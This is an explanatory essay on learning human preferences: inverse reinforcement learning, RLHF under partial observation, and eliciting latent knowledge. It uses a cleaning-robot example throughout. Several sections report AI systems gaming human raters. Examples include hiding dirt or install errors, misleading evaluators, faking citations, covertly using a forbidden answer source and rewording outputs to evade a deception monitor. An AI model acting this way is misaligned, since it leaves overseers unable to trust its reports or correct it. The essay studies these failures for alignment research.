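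The first remedy needs tasks whose goals are beyond doubt. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so are exactly twice as good as one. In the apartment, an inspection by the landlord might work. Suppose the owner has cleaned for ten inspections, clearly wanting the whole place clean, and missed the bed in seven of them. The cleaner now expects this owner to skip the bed about 70% of the time even when they want it clean, compared with 73% if they don't mind the dust. If the owner then skips the bed on five evenings, the cleaner's belief that they want it clean falls only from 50% to 45%. With the inspections as evidence, the cleaner avoids the false certainty of 870,000 to 1, but it still can't tell what the owner wants on an ordinary evening.

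A reminder could help show whether an owner who doesn't sweep under the bed forgot to or doesn't mind the dust. If forgetting is the only possible mistake, an owner who wants the floor clean will sweep there 95% of the time after hearing "what about the bed?", and one who doesn't mind the dust will do so 27% of the time. Seeing the owner sweep after the reminder raises the belief that they want the floor clean from 50% to 78%. Van Roy (2025) makes the same point in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?"

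In the formal argument, answers to questions are more behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could also fit them. Asking works only if people's answers usually reflect what they want. That is still a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than assuming they never forget the bed.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for running a company or designing a city. Cleaning an apartment is probably closer to driving. An owner can forget a place, misjudge how dirty it is or run out of time, and the error model's designer could list most such mistakes in an afternoon.

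Language models may offer another source of assumptions, since the text they learn from is full of people judging one another's mistakes. Dragan (2024), in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalled worrying a decade earlier that a robot told to clean up a room would clear away a beautifully built house of cards. By 2024, Google's Gemini could say that the person probably cared about it. But training still aimed the model at a reward function learned from biased human feedback, and nobody had a dependable way to use what the model had learned about people's wants as the target instead. Asking the model directly was promising but unreliable, though newer models may be more consistent. When Dragan asked one whether it should make people merely think they were happy, it answered no if it had to explain itself and yes if it didn't.

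### How wrong a model of choice can be

Designers know that their models of human choice are wrong, and hope that the errors do little harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when such errors can be tolerated, assuming unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect choices can't safely tolerate any departure from them. One that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices still finds the best plan for the home it observed, provided that the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often.

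So it matters whether the owner forgets the bed on more or less than about half of the evenings.

- If they forget on 40% of evenings, they sweep there 57% of the time. The learner infers that sweeping is worth about 0.6 points net. The true figure is 6, but the learner correctly decides to sweep.
- If they forget on 72%, they sweep 27% of the time. The learner infers −2 and leaves the dust.

Even in the first case, a robot with that estimate would skip the bed for any other job worth 1 point. A learner that is wrong only about β is still guaranteed to rank all plans correctly, not just to find the best one, but any other error in the Boltzmann model removes that guarantee.

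The learner also has to know how much the person discounts the future and how the home responds to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that being nearly right about these doesn't guarantee nearly the right rewards, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every plan the same way. However small the error in either the discount factor or the model of the environment, the learned reward function can be at least 0.5 from the true one, a distance they call very large. Tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to distances close to 1.

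A wrong discount factor causes trouble because shaping terms cancel out only if the learner has the factor exactly right. Suppose the learner assumes 0.9 and the owner's real factor is 0.89. The learner can add a potential of 1,000 points to some situation without changing its predictions. At the real factor, a hundredth of that fails to cancel, so each time the robot enters the situation there is an error of 10 points, as much as a clean apartment is worth.

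These are worst cases. Few learners would give much weight to a potential of 1,000 points in a home where the best result is worth 10. Limiting the candidate reward functions may also avoid some of the problem, as Skalse and Abate note, as long as the true one remains among them. Their results still show that a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence for the learned rewards. Skalse and Abate recommend examining those rewards before relying on them, and combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence.

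### People who are still learning

Some mistakes fade with practice. Someone who has just moved into a home may try cleaning with a mop, a vacuum cleaner and a damp cloth before settling on the cloth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from a person who is still finding out what works or what they like.

The paper first assumes only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite, but it can't learn how much they like the alternatives. Someone who picks the cloth every time may find the mop useless or exactly as good. Both fit the assumption, so a robot that finds the cloth missing can't tell whether the mop would be an acceptable substitute.

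The second model assumes that the person's estimates approach the truth over time but that their choices stay Boltzmann-rational. The observer counts how often they choose each option and infers the options' relative values from those counts. If they use the cloth 73% of the time and the vacuum 27%, and β is 0.5, the cloth is worth 2 points more. Early experiments distort the counts, but their effect shrinks as evenings accumulate. The paper proves that the average error falls towards zero under suitable conditions, including that the person keeps trying every option often enough.

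So a person who keeps making mistakes can reveal more about what they want than one who stops, but only if the mistakes follow the formula. If the owner uses the vacuum on 27% of evenings because the cloth is in the wash, the 2 points don't measure what the owner wants.

### Means mistaken for ends

A learner can also go wrong when the person makes no mistake. Suppose the owner tidies the hallway only because guests are coming. A robot that treats the tidy hallway as an end, rather than a means of preparing for the visit, will give it points even when no guests are coming.

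This may look harmless, since the owner did choose to tidy the hallway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, showed with a three-state example that it can lead to the worst possible result. Translated to the hallway, it works like this:

- An ordinary evening is worth 0. On each one, there is a 1-in-15 chance that friends propose a visit.
- If they do, the robot spends the next evening tidying the hallway, which costs the owner 1 point in noise and disruption.
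- The robot can then let the visit go ahead, which is worth 20 points, or put it off and tidy again. After a visit, ordinary evenings resume.

A full round takes 17 evenings on average, made up of 15 ordinary ones, one of tidying and one with a visit. Suppose the robot has learned the right rewards, except that it gives an evening of tidying 2 points instead of −1.

| Plan | Owner's average per evening | Robot's average per evening |
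| --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy once, then let the guests come | (20 − 1) / 17 = 1.1 | (20 + 2) / 17 = 1.3 |
| Keep tidying and putting the guests off | −1 | 2 |

The robot tidies the hallway forever and the guests never come, even though it gives a visit ten times as many points as an evening of tidying, because visits are rare and it can tidy every night. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable to this failure. The person's real goal must be one the machine can rarely reach, and there must be a step towards it that the machine can easily repeat but is worth much less than average in itself.

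The extra points come from how people choose. In the usual method of learning from comparisons, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks one, and the learner assumes that they compared only the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what will happen next. An owner picks the clip that ends with a tidy hallway because they expect guests to arrive afterwards. The total future reward that someone expects from a situation is its *value*, and the learner wrongly counts some of this value as reward.

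Marklund and colleagues proved that if the clips show single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations, a learner with unlimited data will learn only the value, up to a constant. In the hallway example, it would learn to give about 17 points to an evening of tidying and 19 to a visit, relative to an ordinary evening. Longer clips teach a mixture of reward and value, and in this example a mixture of 87% reward and 13% value is enough to keep the guests away. The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that the single-step result also holds for people with mistaken expectations. If an owner wrongly thinks that lighting candles brings visitors, the robot will learn to value lit candles.

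Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to fetching a key. Researchers trained an agent with a reward function learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent went up the ladder, which suggests that the reward reflected people's expectation of the key. But Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem about slight mixing only for the three-state example, and they think their definition of mixing is too strict for most real cases. How often this happens outside games is unknown.

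Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had already proposed a repair, which is to assume that people score a clip like this:

score = sum of the rewards during the clip + value the person expects from its final situation

The learner estimates the person's rewards and expectations from their choices, then keeps only the rewards. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the formula is a normative assumption about how people plan. It allows for mistakes about the future, as long as the person chooses according to what they expect.

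Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so they thought every corner was close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered nearly the same reward function from each. An earlier method, which scores each step by comparing it with the best one available, assumes the person's beliefs are correct, so it could wrongly infer that the second person liked the other corners.

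The repair needs a lot of data. With short clips that ended in different places, the learner needed about 15,000 choices from simulated people, who chose exactly as the formula assumes, to bring its typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same situation, because the expected future was the same for both and cancelled out. For the hallway, the cleaner could describe two weeks with equal amounts of work, each ending with guests at the door and a tidy hallway. The hallway would be tidy all week in one and a mess until an hour before the guests came in the other. An owner who wants it tidy only for the guests should have no preference between the two.

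## Learning from ratings when the person sees only part of the result

Judging a finished job takes an owner much less effort than demonstrating it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from a person's judgements alone:

1. The robot starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of it and picks the one closer to a backflip.
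2. The computer fits a *reward model*, which is the reward function that best explains the person's choices so far.
3. The robot practises by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as its reward.
4. The person compares new clips, chosen from the pairs where the computer is least sure of the answer, and the cycle repeats.

The person made about 900 choices in less than an hour, which was enough to teach the flip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. Developers now use versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

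The second step usually relies on the Boltzmann model with two options. If G is the *return* of a result, meaning its total reward, then

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. If β is 1 and someone picks the thorough clean about 2,981 times as often as the cover-up, they must value it 8 points more, because e⁸ is about 2,981. If they pick the two equally often, the difference is 0. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that enough comparisons therefore determine the return of every result, up to a constant that doesn't affect any decision. The learner may still divide a return wrongly among the steps that led to it, as with the sofa, but it can work out the best policy for this home.

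All of this assumes that the person sees everything that happened. In the 2017 project, the researchers also tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video, and the people watching approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Such lines wouldn't help an owner notice crumbs hidden under a sofa.

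### Ratings follow what the person believes

*Partial observation* is the part of the result that the person judging it can see, which in the apartment is usually the visible surfaces. Suppose an owner who wants a thorough job sees a tidy room and believes with probability 0.8 that the cleaner did the hidden parts too. Lang and colleagues assume that people rate what they see by its expected value, given what they believe happened. If a thorough job is worth 10 to the owner and a surface-only job is worth 2, the owner rates the tidy room 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, whichever job the cleaner did.

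Standard training treats the rating as a judgement of what actually happened, so it learns that both jobs are worth 8.4.

| Job | True value | Rating | Time cost | True net value | Net value in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough clean | 10 | 8.4 | 3 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Cover-up | 2 | 8.4 | 1 | 1 | 7.4 |

The cleaner learns to cover up the dirt. Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the person always sees the same thing in a given situation, standard training with unlimited comparisons favours whichever policy looks best to them.

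Suspicion alone doesn't help the owner. An owner who thinks a tidy room is only 50% likely to be thoroughly clean rates both jobs 6, and the cover-up still comes out 2 points ahead because it takes less time. An owner who knew exactly how the cleaner behaves could rate it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

Suspicion can also lead the cleaner to waste the owner's time proving that the apartment is clean. Suppose the cleaner can do a thorough job and then show the owner under every piece of furniture, which uses up another point's worth of the owner's time. The owner is then sure the apartment is clean, so the rating is 10 and the net value is 6. If the owner instead sees the result of a cover-up and believes with probability p that the job was thorough, the apparent net value is 1 + 8p. The cleaner therefore chooses the cover-up when p is above 0.625,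 and when p is lower, cleans thoroughly and gives a tour the owner would rather have skipped.

Lang and colleagues named both failures. They first measure how much, on average, a policy leads the person to overestimate its results and how much it leads the person to underestimate them. They then compare the learned policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the learned policy causes more overestimation than the reference policy and looks better to the person.
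- *Overjustification* means that the learned policy causes less underestimation than the reference policy but is worth less to the person.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan what comes next.

Their main theorem again assumes that each situation always looks the same to the person. It says that if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't the best-looking one, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic:

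apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return than the truly best one but a lower true return, so it must cause more overestimation or less underestimation. The tour loses 1 point but removes the suspicious owner's underestimation, so it is overjustification. The cover-up makes the trusting owner overestimate the result by 6.4 points, so it is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because no owner underestimates its result. Neither definition requires the machine to intend anything.

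### Errors hidden in a software log

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated tasks in which an assistant installs software and a simulated person sees only the log.

In the first task, the assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. It can let errors appear in the log or add a command that hides them. If the CUDA installation fails and the errors are hidden, the log looks the same as if the assistant had not tried. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth 10. A failed installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more.

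In the second task, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A normal installation prints no message when it succeeds, so to the person it looks the same as skipping NumPy. The assistant can ask for a long log that shows the installation worked, but the person dislikes reading it.

The researchers compared standard training with a version that was given exactly what the person would believe after seeing each log. This second version searched for rewards that explained the person's choices given those beliefs.

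| Task and chance of success | What the person makes of a silent log | Best action | Standard training | Training that models the person's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to be a hidden failure | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to be a hidden failure | Skip it | Install, show errors | Skip it |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to be a quiet success | Install normally | Skip it | Install normally |
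| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to be a quiet success | Install normally | Install with a long log | Install normally |

In the first row, installing CUDA with errors showing is worth 3.5 points on average, and installing it with errors hidden is worth 3. But hiding errors looks worth 4.5 to the person, because they often mistake a hidden failure for a sensible decision not to try. Standard training stops favouring hiding errors only if the person is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

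The person in the second row is that suspicious. The CUDA installation will almost certainly fail, so the assistant should skip it and keep the 1 point for the drivers. Standard training instead teaches it to attempt the installation, which is worth −2.5 points on average, because this person rates a visible failure higher than no output.

Modelling what the person sees led to the best action in three of the four cases, but made no difference in the first. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. The person's choices therefore reveal only the average value of those two kinds of success, and the learner can greatly overvalue the one with errors hidden. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. In the NumPy task, the other comparisons contained enough information to determine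 every value.

### Different values behind the same rating

The apartment has a similar gap. Suppose the learner knows that the owner believes a tidy room is thoroughly clean with probability 0.8, and has seen enough comparisons with an untouched mess to know that they rate it 8.4. That gives it one equation with two unknowns:

0.8 × (value of a thorough clean) + 0.2 × (value of a cover-up) = 8.4

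| Value of thorough clean | Value of cover-up | Rating of a tidy room | Better job after time costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 | Thorough clean, 7 to 1 |
| 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.72 + 1.68 = 8.4 | Cover-up, 7.4 to 5.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 6.4 + 2 = 8.4 | Cover-up, 9 to 5 |

The first owner wants a thorough job, the second doesn't care what is hidden, and the third prefers some hidden dirt. All three give the same ratings as long as they see only the surfaces. Adding 1 point to the value of a thorough clean and taking 4 from the value of a cover-up never changes the rating, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Lang and colleagues proved that, even when the learner knows the person's beliefs exactly, feedback determines the returns only up to a constant and changes that cancel out in this way. Unlike shaping, this kind of ambiguity can affect which plan is best in the home where the learner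 was trained.

Under the presentable hypothesis as first stated, with both jobs worth 10, the rating would be 10 rather than 8.4. A learner that was certain of the scale could therefore rule out that hypothesis. But we chose the scale for convenience, and someone who likes tidy rooms slightly less, like the second owner in the table, would give the same ratings as someone who wants the sofa moved.

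The learner can tell these owners apart by comparing their ratings of a room that looks the same when their beliefs about it have changed. Suppose the cleaner leaves after twenty minutes, and each owner now thinks there is only a 0.3 chance of a thorough job. The first owner's rating falls to 4.4, the second's stays at 8.4 and the third's rises to 9.4. Each owner's two ratings give the learner two equations, which it can solve for both values.

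Lang and Forré (2025) developed this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They suppose that a person judges a result by a few features, such as how tidy the surfaces are and how clean the hidden places are, and has a belief about how strongly each is present. They think it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to every possible course of events. The rating is the sum of these believed strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. If these beliefs are known, the learner can attribute the rating to what the person thought had happened. For the robot hand, praise for a grasp that never took place would then be evidence that the person values grasping.

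Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs vary enough across the things they see to cover every combination of features that can occur. In the apartment example, the ordinary evening and the twenty-minute one provide enough variation, because the rooms look equally tidy but the owner believes different things about the hidden places.

The learner has to know those beliefs, though, and it will never know them exactly. Suppose the first owner's belief after the twenty-minute visit was really 0.5, so they rated the room 6, but the learner assumes it was 0.3. It then infers that a thorough clean is worth about 9.4 and a cover-up about 4.6, instead of 10 and 2, and still recommends the thorough clean. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small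 depends on how much the beliefs differ. If the learner assumes beliefs of 0.8 and 0.75 when the second is really 0.7, it infers that a cover-up is worth −4.4 instead of 2.

More ratings don't remove the errors that arise when the person sees only part of the result. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) reports the same for cases where the learner sees only part of the situation. Its bound on the error in the learned rewards has one term that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another that depends on how well the learner estimates what it can't see.

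Lang and Forré accept that nobody can list all the features a real person uses. They suggest taking the concepts that large AI models have already learned and building from them a model flexible enough to represent every set of values and ratings that the person's true beliefs would allow. They support this with proofs but have not yet tested it in experiments.

### Inspecting some of the work

The owner could also look under the sofa. Suppose they inspect a proportion q of jobs, chosen so that the cleaner can't predict which. They rate inspected jobs at their true value, 10 or 2, and give any other tidy room 8.4. After time costs, the average is

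- for a thorough clean, 10q + 8.4(1 − q) − 3
- for a cover-up, 2q + 8.4(1 − q) − 1

The ratings for uninspected rooms cancel, which leaves a difference of 8q − 2. A thorough clean earns more only if q is above 0.25.

| Proportion inspected | Thorough clean | Cover-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 4.2 |

The threshold is 2/8, or 25%, because doing the job properly scores 2 points less than an undiscovered cover-up, and a cover-up loses 8 points when the owner finds it. An extra penalty of 12 points for each discovered cover-up would lower the threshold to 2/20, or 10%. The learner would have to treat this penalty as a deterrent. Otherwise, it would estimate that the owner values a cover-up at −10.

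The 25% figure applies to a learner that only tries to earn high ratings. A learner that records which ratings followed an inspection could do better. From the inspected jobs, it would learn that this owner gives 10 to one result and 2 to the other. With enough inspected jobs, this would remove the ambiguity even if q were only 1%. The learner could then choose the thorough clean because the owner values it, regardless of the chance of being caught. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a few judgements based on a full view, which take more effort to collect, with many based on a partial view.

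In practice, people who rate AI systems often do no checking at all. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that supports its answers with invented references. Raters can distinguish an answer that looks sourced from one that really is only by checking the references, a laborious step that training on people's preferences usually skips.

### Inspections that miss things

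An owner may look under the sofa and still miss the dirt. If inspections catch a proportion c of cover-ups, and the owner gives the rest a 10, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.25/c. An owner whose inspections catch half of the cover-ups would have to inspect more than half of the jobs.

Training can also make c fall. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks, then had people judge the results. In one task, the judges had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. They had the whole passage or program in front of them, but the time limit restricted their view of it.

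Training made people approve the models' answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, and their programs 14 points more often, but the work was barely more correct. People also missed more errors. With one version of the question-answering reward, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. Their acceptance of incorrect programs rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were hard to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for. Those models are now old, but the researchers used an ordinary training method and didn't try to produce misleading behaviour.

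If we apply the question-answering figures to the apartment, inspections would catch 59% of cover-ups before training and 35% afterwards. The owner would have to inspect 72% of jobs after training, up from 42% before.

One explanation, from the online discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, is that training discourages the misrepresentations raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so those that remain are harder to catch. One participant doubted that this would be disastrous, because looking good and being good usually coincide, so a system trained on ratings should also learn some of the real aim. The other replied that whenever the two differ during training, the system gets more reward by pursuing the rating. The apartment example gives some support to both views. The cleaner would learn to wipe the tables properly, because the owner can see them, and to leave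 the dust under the sofa.

Asking raters to confirm their judgements may not reveal much. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. It also corrupted the preferences used to train reward models. The reward signal was fairly robust, halving only when between a sixth and a third of the preferences were wrong, but the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed. With half of the preferences wrong, choosing the outputs that the reward model scored highest was no better than choosing at random, yet its scores kept rising, which would have misled a developer who looked only at them.

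Another machine may be able to inspect the parts of a result that the person doesn't see. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models as agents that answered questions by searching. The agents could also use a forbidden source of correct answers. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised their use of this source from less than 1% of the time to at least 99.7%, and the trained agents sometimes presented what they found there as the result of an ordinary search.

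A fixed deception monitor worked at first, but use of the forbidden source rose again as the agents found wording that it didn't catch. By the end, two of the three agents were using that source almost every time.

Li and colleagues had more success with a monitor that kept learning alongside the agent. It read the full record of what the agent had done and had to quote evidence for any accusation. The agent lost reward only if a separate verifier confirmed that the quotes were in the record and supported the accusation. Use of the forbidden source fell to about zero, and the agents answered 38–47% of questions correctly without it, up from 16–33% before training. The method still worked when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. But when the researchers removed the simple check that the quotes were genuine, the verifier accepted about half of the false accusations, and use of the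 forbidden source went back to nearly 100%.

As with inspections, the expected penalty must exceed what the agent gains by deceiving. The method also requires a record that contains the evidence. A log of searches shows whether an agent used a forbidden source, but the entry in a cleaner's log might be "living room done" after either job.

### Rating the job after living with it

An owner who waits a month before rating the apartment may find the dirt without looking for it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they drop an earring during that month and have to move the sofa. Waiting then has the same effect as an inspection rate of 0.3, which is just enough to make a thorough clean worthwhile. If the chance were 10%, waiting wouldn't help.

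In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried delaying the rating until after the purchase, using chatbots that advise shoppers. A chatbot can earn a high immediate rating by raising a customer's hopes, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks, but it can't change what the customer finds after buying the television. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate the purchase and what the customer discovered afterwards, and asked for the rating only after that. A language model also gave the ratings used in training.

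They then tested two chatbots on 200 real people, who were told what they needed from a product and used a chatbot to learn about the options. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
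| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second. On average, customers of the first would have been better off buying nothing, which counts as 0.

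A missing feature is easy to simulate because the shop's data records it. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Simulating a month in the apartment helps only if the simulation includes what the cleaner left under the sofa. The person may also never be able to trace some consequences to their cause, as when an owner with a dust allergy sneezes for weeks and blames pollen.

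### Asking the machine what it knows

The cleaner knows what is under the sofa, so the owner could ask it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied how to get a truthful answer from a machine in this position. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast people like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place.

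To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The problem is to extract this information. The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations, and to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

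- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out about the room into an answer that people understand.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, and more such cases won't help distinguish them. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. In the apartment, both would answer correctly about a bare floor. If dust had been hidden under the sofa, the direct translator would report it when asked, while the human simulator would say the floor is probably clean, because the owner would think so.

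Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. Suppose an owner answers 1,000 training questions and gets 10 wrong because they missed some dust. A perfect human simulator would match all 1,000 answers and a perfect direct translator only 990, so training that rewards agreement with the owner would favour the human simulator.

More cameras would catch some of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues thought adding them was sensible but didn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every camera. They wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, and tested each idea by trying to construct a situation in which it would produce the human simulator. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. With a solution, the owner could ask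 about the sofa before giving a score, which would bring the ratings closer to those of a person who sees everything. But the machine's concepts may not match the owner's. It may represent the dust as particles at thousands of positions, and someone would still have to determine which arrangements this owner would call clean.

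## Choosing questions and tests that separate the hypotheses

A cleaner that chooses its own questions can learn more by first working out how much each answer would change its beliefs. An owner could answer a thousand questions about bare floors without the cleaner learning what the owner wants done about the dust under the sofa.

The usual unit of uncertainty is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in two hypotheses with even odds. For any set of hypotheses with probabilities p, the uncertainty H, called entropy, is the sum of −p × log₂ p. At odds of 9 to 1 it is 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is 0. The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in this uncertainty:

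information gain = H(beliefs now) − sum, over the possible answers, of P(answer) × H(beliefs after that answer)

*Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) applies this formula to image search. When a request fits several pictures, the system considers questions such as whether the dog or the cat should change. A language model predicts how a user looking for each picture would answer, and the system asks the question with the highest expected gain.

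In the apartment, the cleaner can ask the owner to choose between pictures of two finished results. Suppose the odds are even, β is 0.5, and the pictures show the hidden places too. For the choice between a room that is clean underneath but untidy and a cover-up, the calculation goes like this:

1. An owner who wants a thorough job picks the untidy room with probability 0.88. One who wants a presentable apartment picks it with probability 0.007.
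2. Overall, the owner picks the untidy room 44% of the time. Belief in the thorough hypothesis then rises to 99%, leaving 0.06 bits of uncertainty.
3. The other 56% of the time, the owner picks the cover-up. Belief in the thorough hypothesis falls to 11%, leaving 0.49 bits.
4. The average left over is 0.30 bits. The cleaner started with 1 bit, so the information gain is 0.70.

| Choice offered | Picks the first, if thorough | Picks the first, if presentable | Information gain, in bits |
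| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy room, clean throughout, or messy room | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Cover-up, or messy room | 73% | 99.3% | 0.13 |
| Thorough clean, or cover-up | 98% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Clean underneath but untidy, or cover-up | 88% | 0.7% | 0.70 |

The last choice works better than the third, which seems the more obvious one to offer, because the proxy, a tidy-looking room, favours one result while the intended task may favour the other. A question should show the person a case where the proxy and the intended task favour different results.

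The person also has to see the details that distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose the picture of the cover-up shows only the surfaces, and an owner who wants a thorough job believes with probability 0.8 that the hidden places are clean. As before, that owner values the tidy room at 8.4, compared with 6 for the untidy one, and picks the cover-up 77% of the time. The information gain drops to 0.11 bits. A cleaner that assumed the owner knew about the dirt would do even worse, because it would treat that choice as strong evidence for the presentable hypothesis.

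Most systems pick the best next question instead of planning a whole series. *Project Hermes* (2026), which checks health predictions from wearable devices by asking the wearer yes-or-no questions, picks one question at a time because planning ahead is slow. On synthetic data, this achieved 94% of the information gain of planning three questions ahead and took one or two seconds instead of more than thirty.

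Information gain counts all uncertainty equally. Even learning whether the owner prefers lemon or lavender soap could yield a full bit of information, so whether a question justifies interrupting the owner depends on what the answer would change.

### Asking about things that never happened

A cleaner can ask how the owner would feel about dirt hidden under the sofa without hiding any there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that learns a reward function from imagined behaviour before the machine is put to use. It generates the behaviour with a model of the environment and searches for informative examples. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which used a modified version for comparison, explains that the person accepts or rejects each imagined situation, and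 that several reward models learn together from the answers.

Asking a person to judge imagined behavior lets a machine learn about dangerous situations without entering them. It can also expose a bad reward function early. If the cleaner's reward model assigns the maximum reward to a cover-up, the owner can reject an imagined cover-up before the cleaner attempts one.

In simulated tests on handwritten digits, navigation and car racing, ReQueST needed fewer answers than earlier methods, and its reward models worked well in new environments. The most informative examples weren't always realistic, and the best balance between informativeness and realism varied from task to task. The method assumes that the user can judge what they see. An owner can probably judge a picture of dust under a sofa, but perhaps not a year's cleaning schedule.

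### Asking for another demonstration

Some preferences are easier to show than to judge. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who guides a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have found it too hard to control everything at once. Standard methods assume the person doesn't care.

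Merker and colleagues replace the single reliability β with a separate one for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(sum, over the features, of βᵢ × weightᵢ × featureᵢ)

If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its β is 0, and the path is equally probable whatever weight they give to the laptop. The demonstrations then contain no evidence about that weight. The method, called ASQ, looks for such features and asks about them:

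1. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Features that a person controls carefully should vary little.
2. It compares this variation with simulations in which people did or didn't attend to the feature, because a large variation in cup angle may be a small one in distance. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork.
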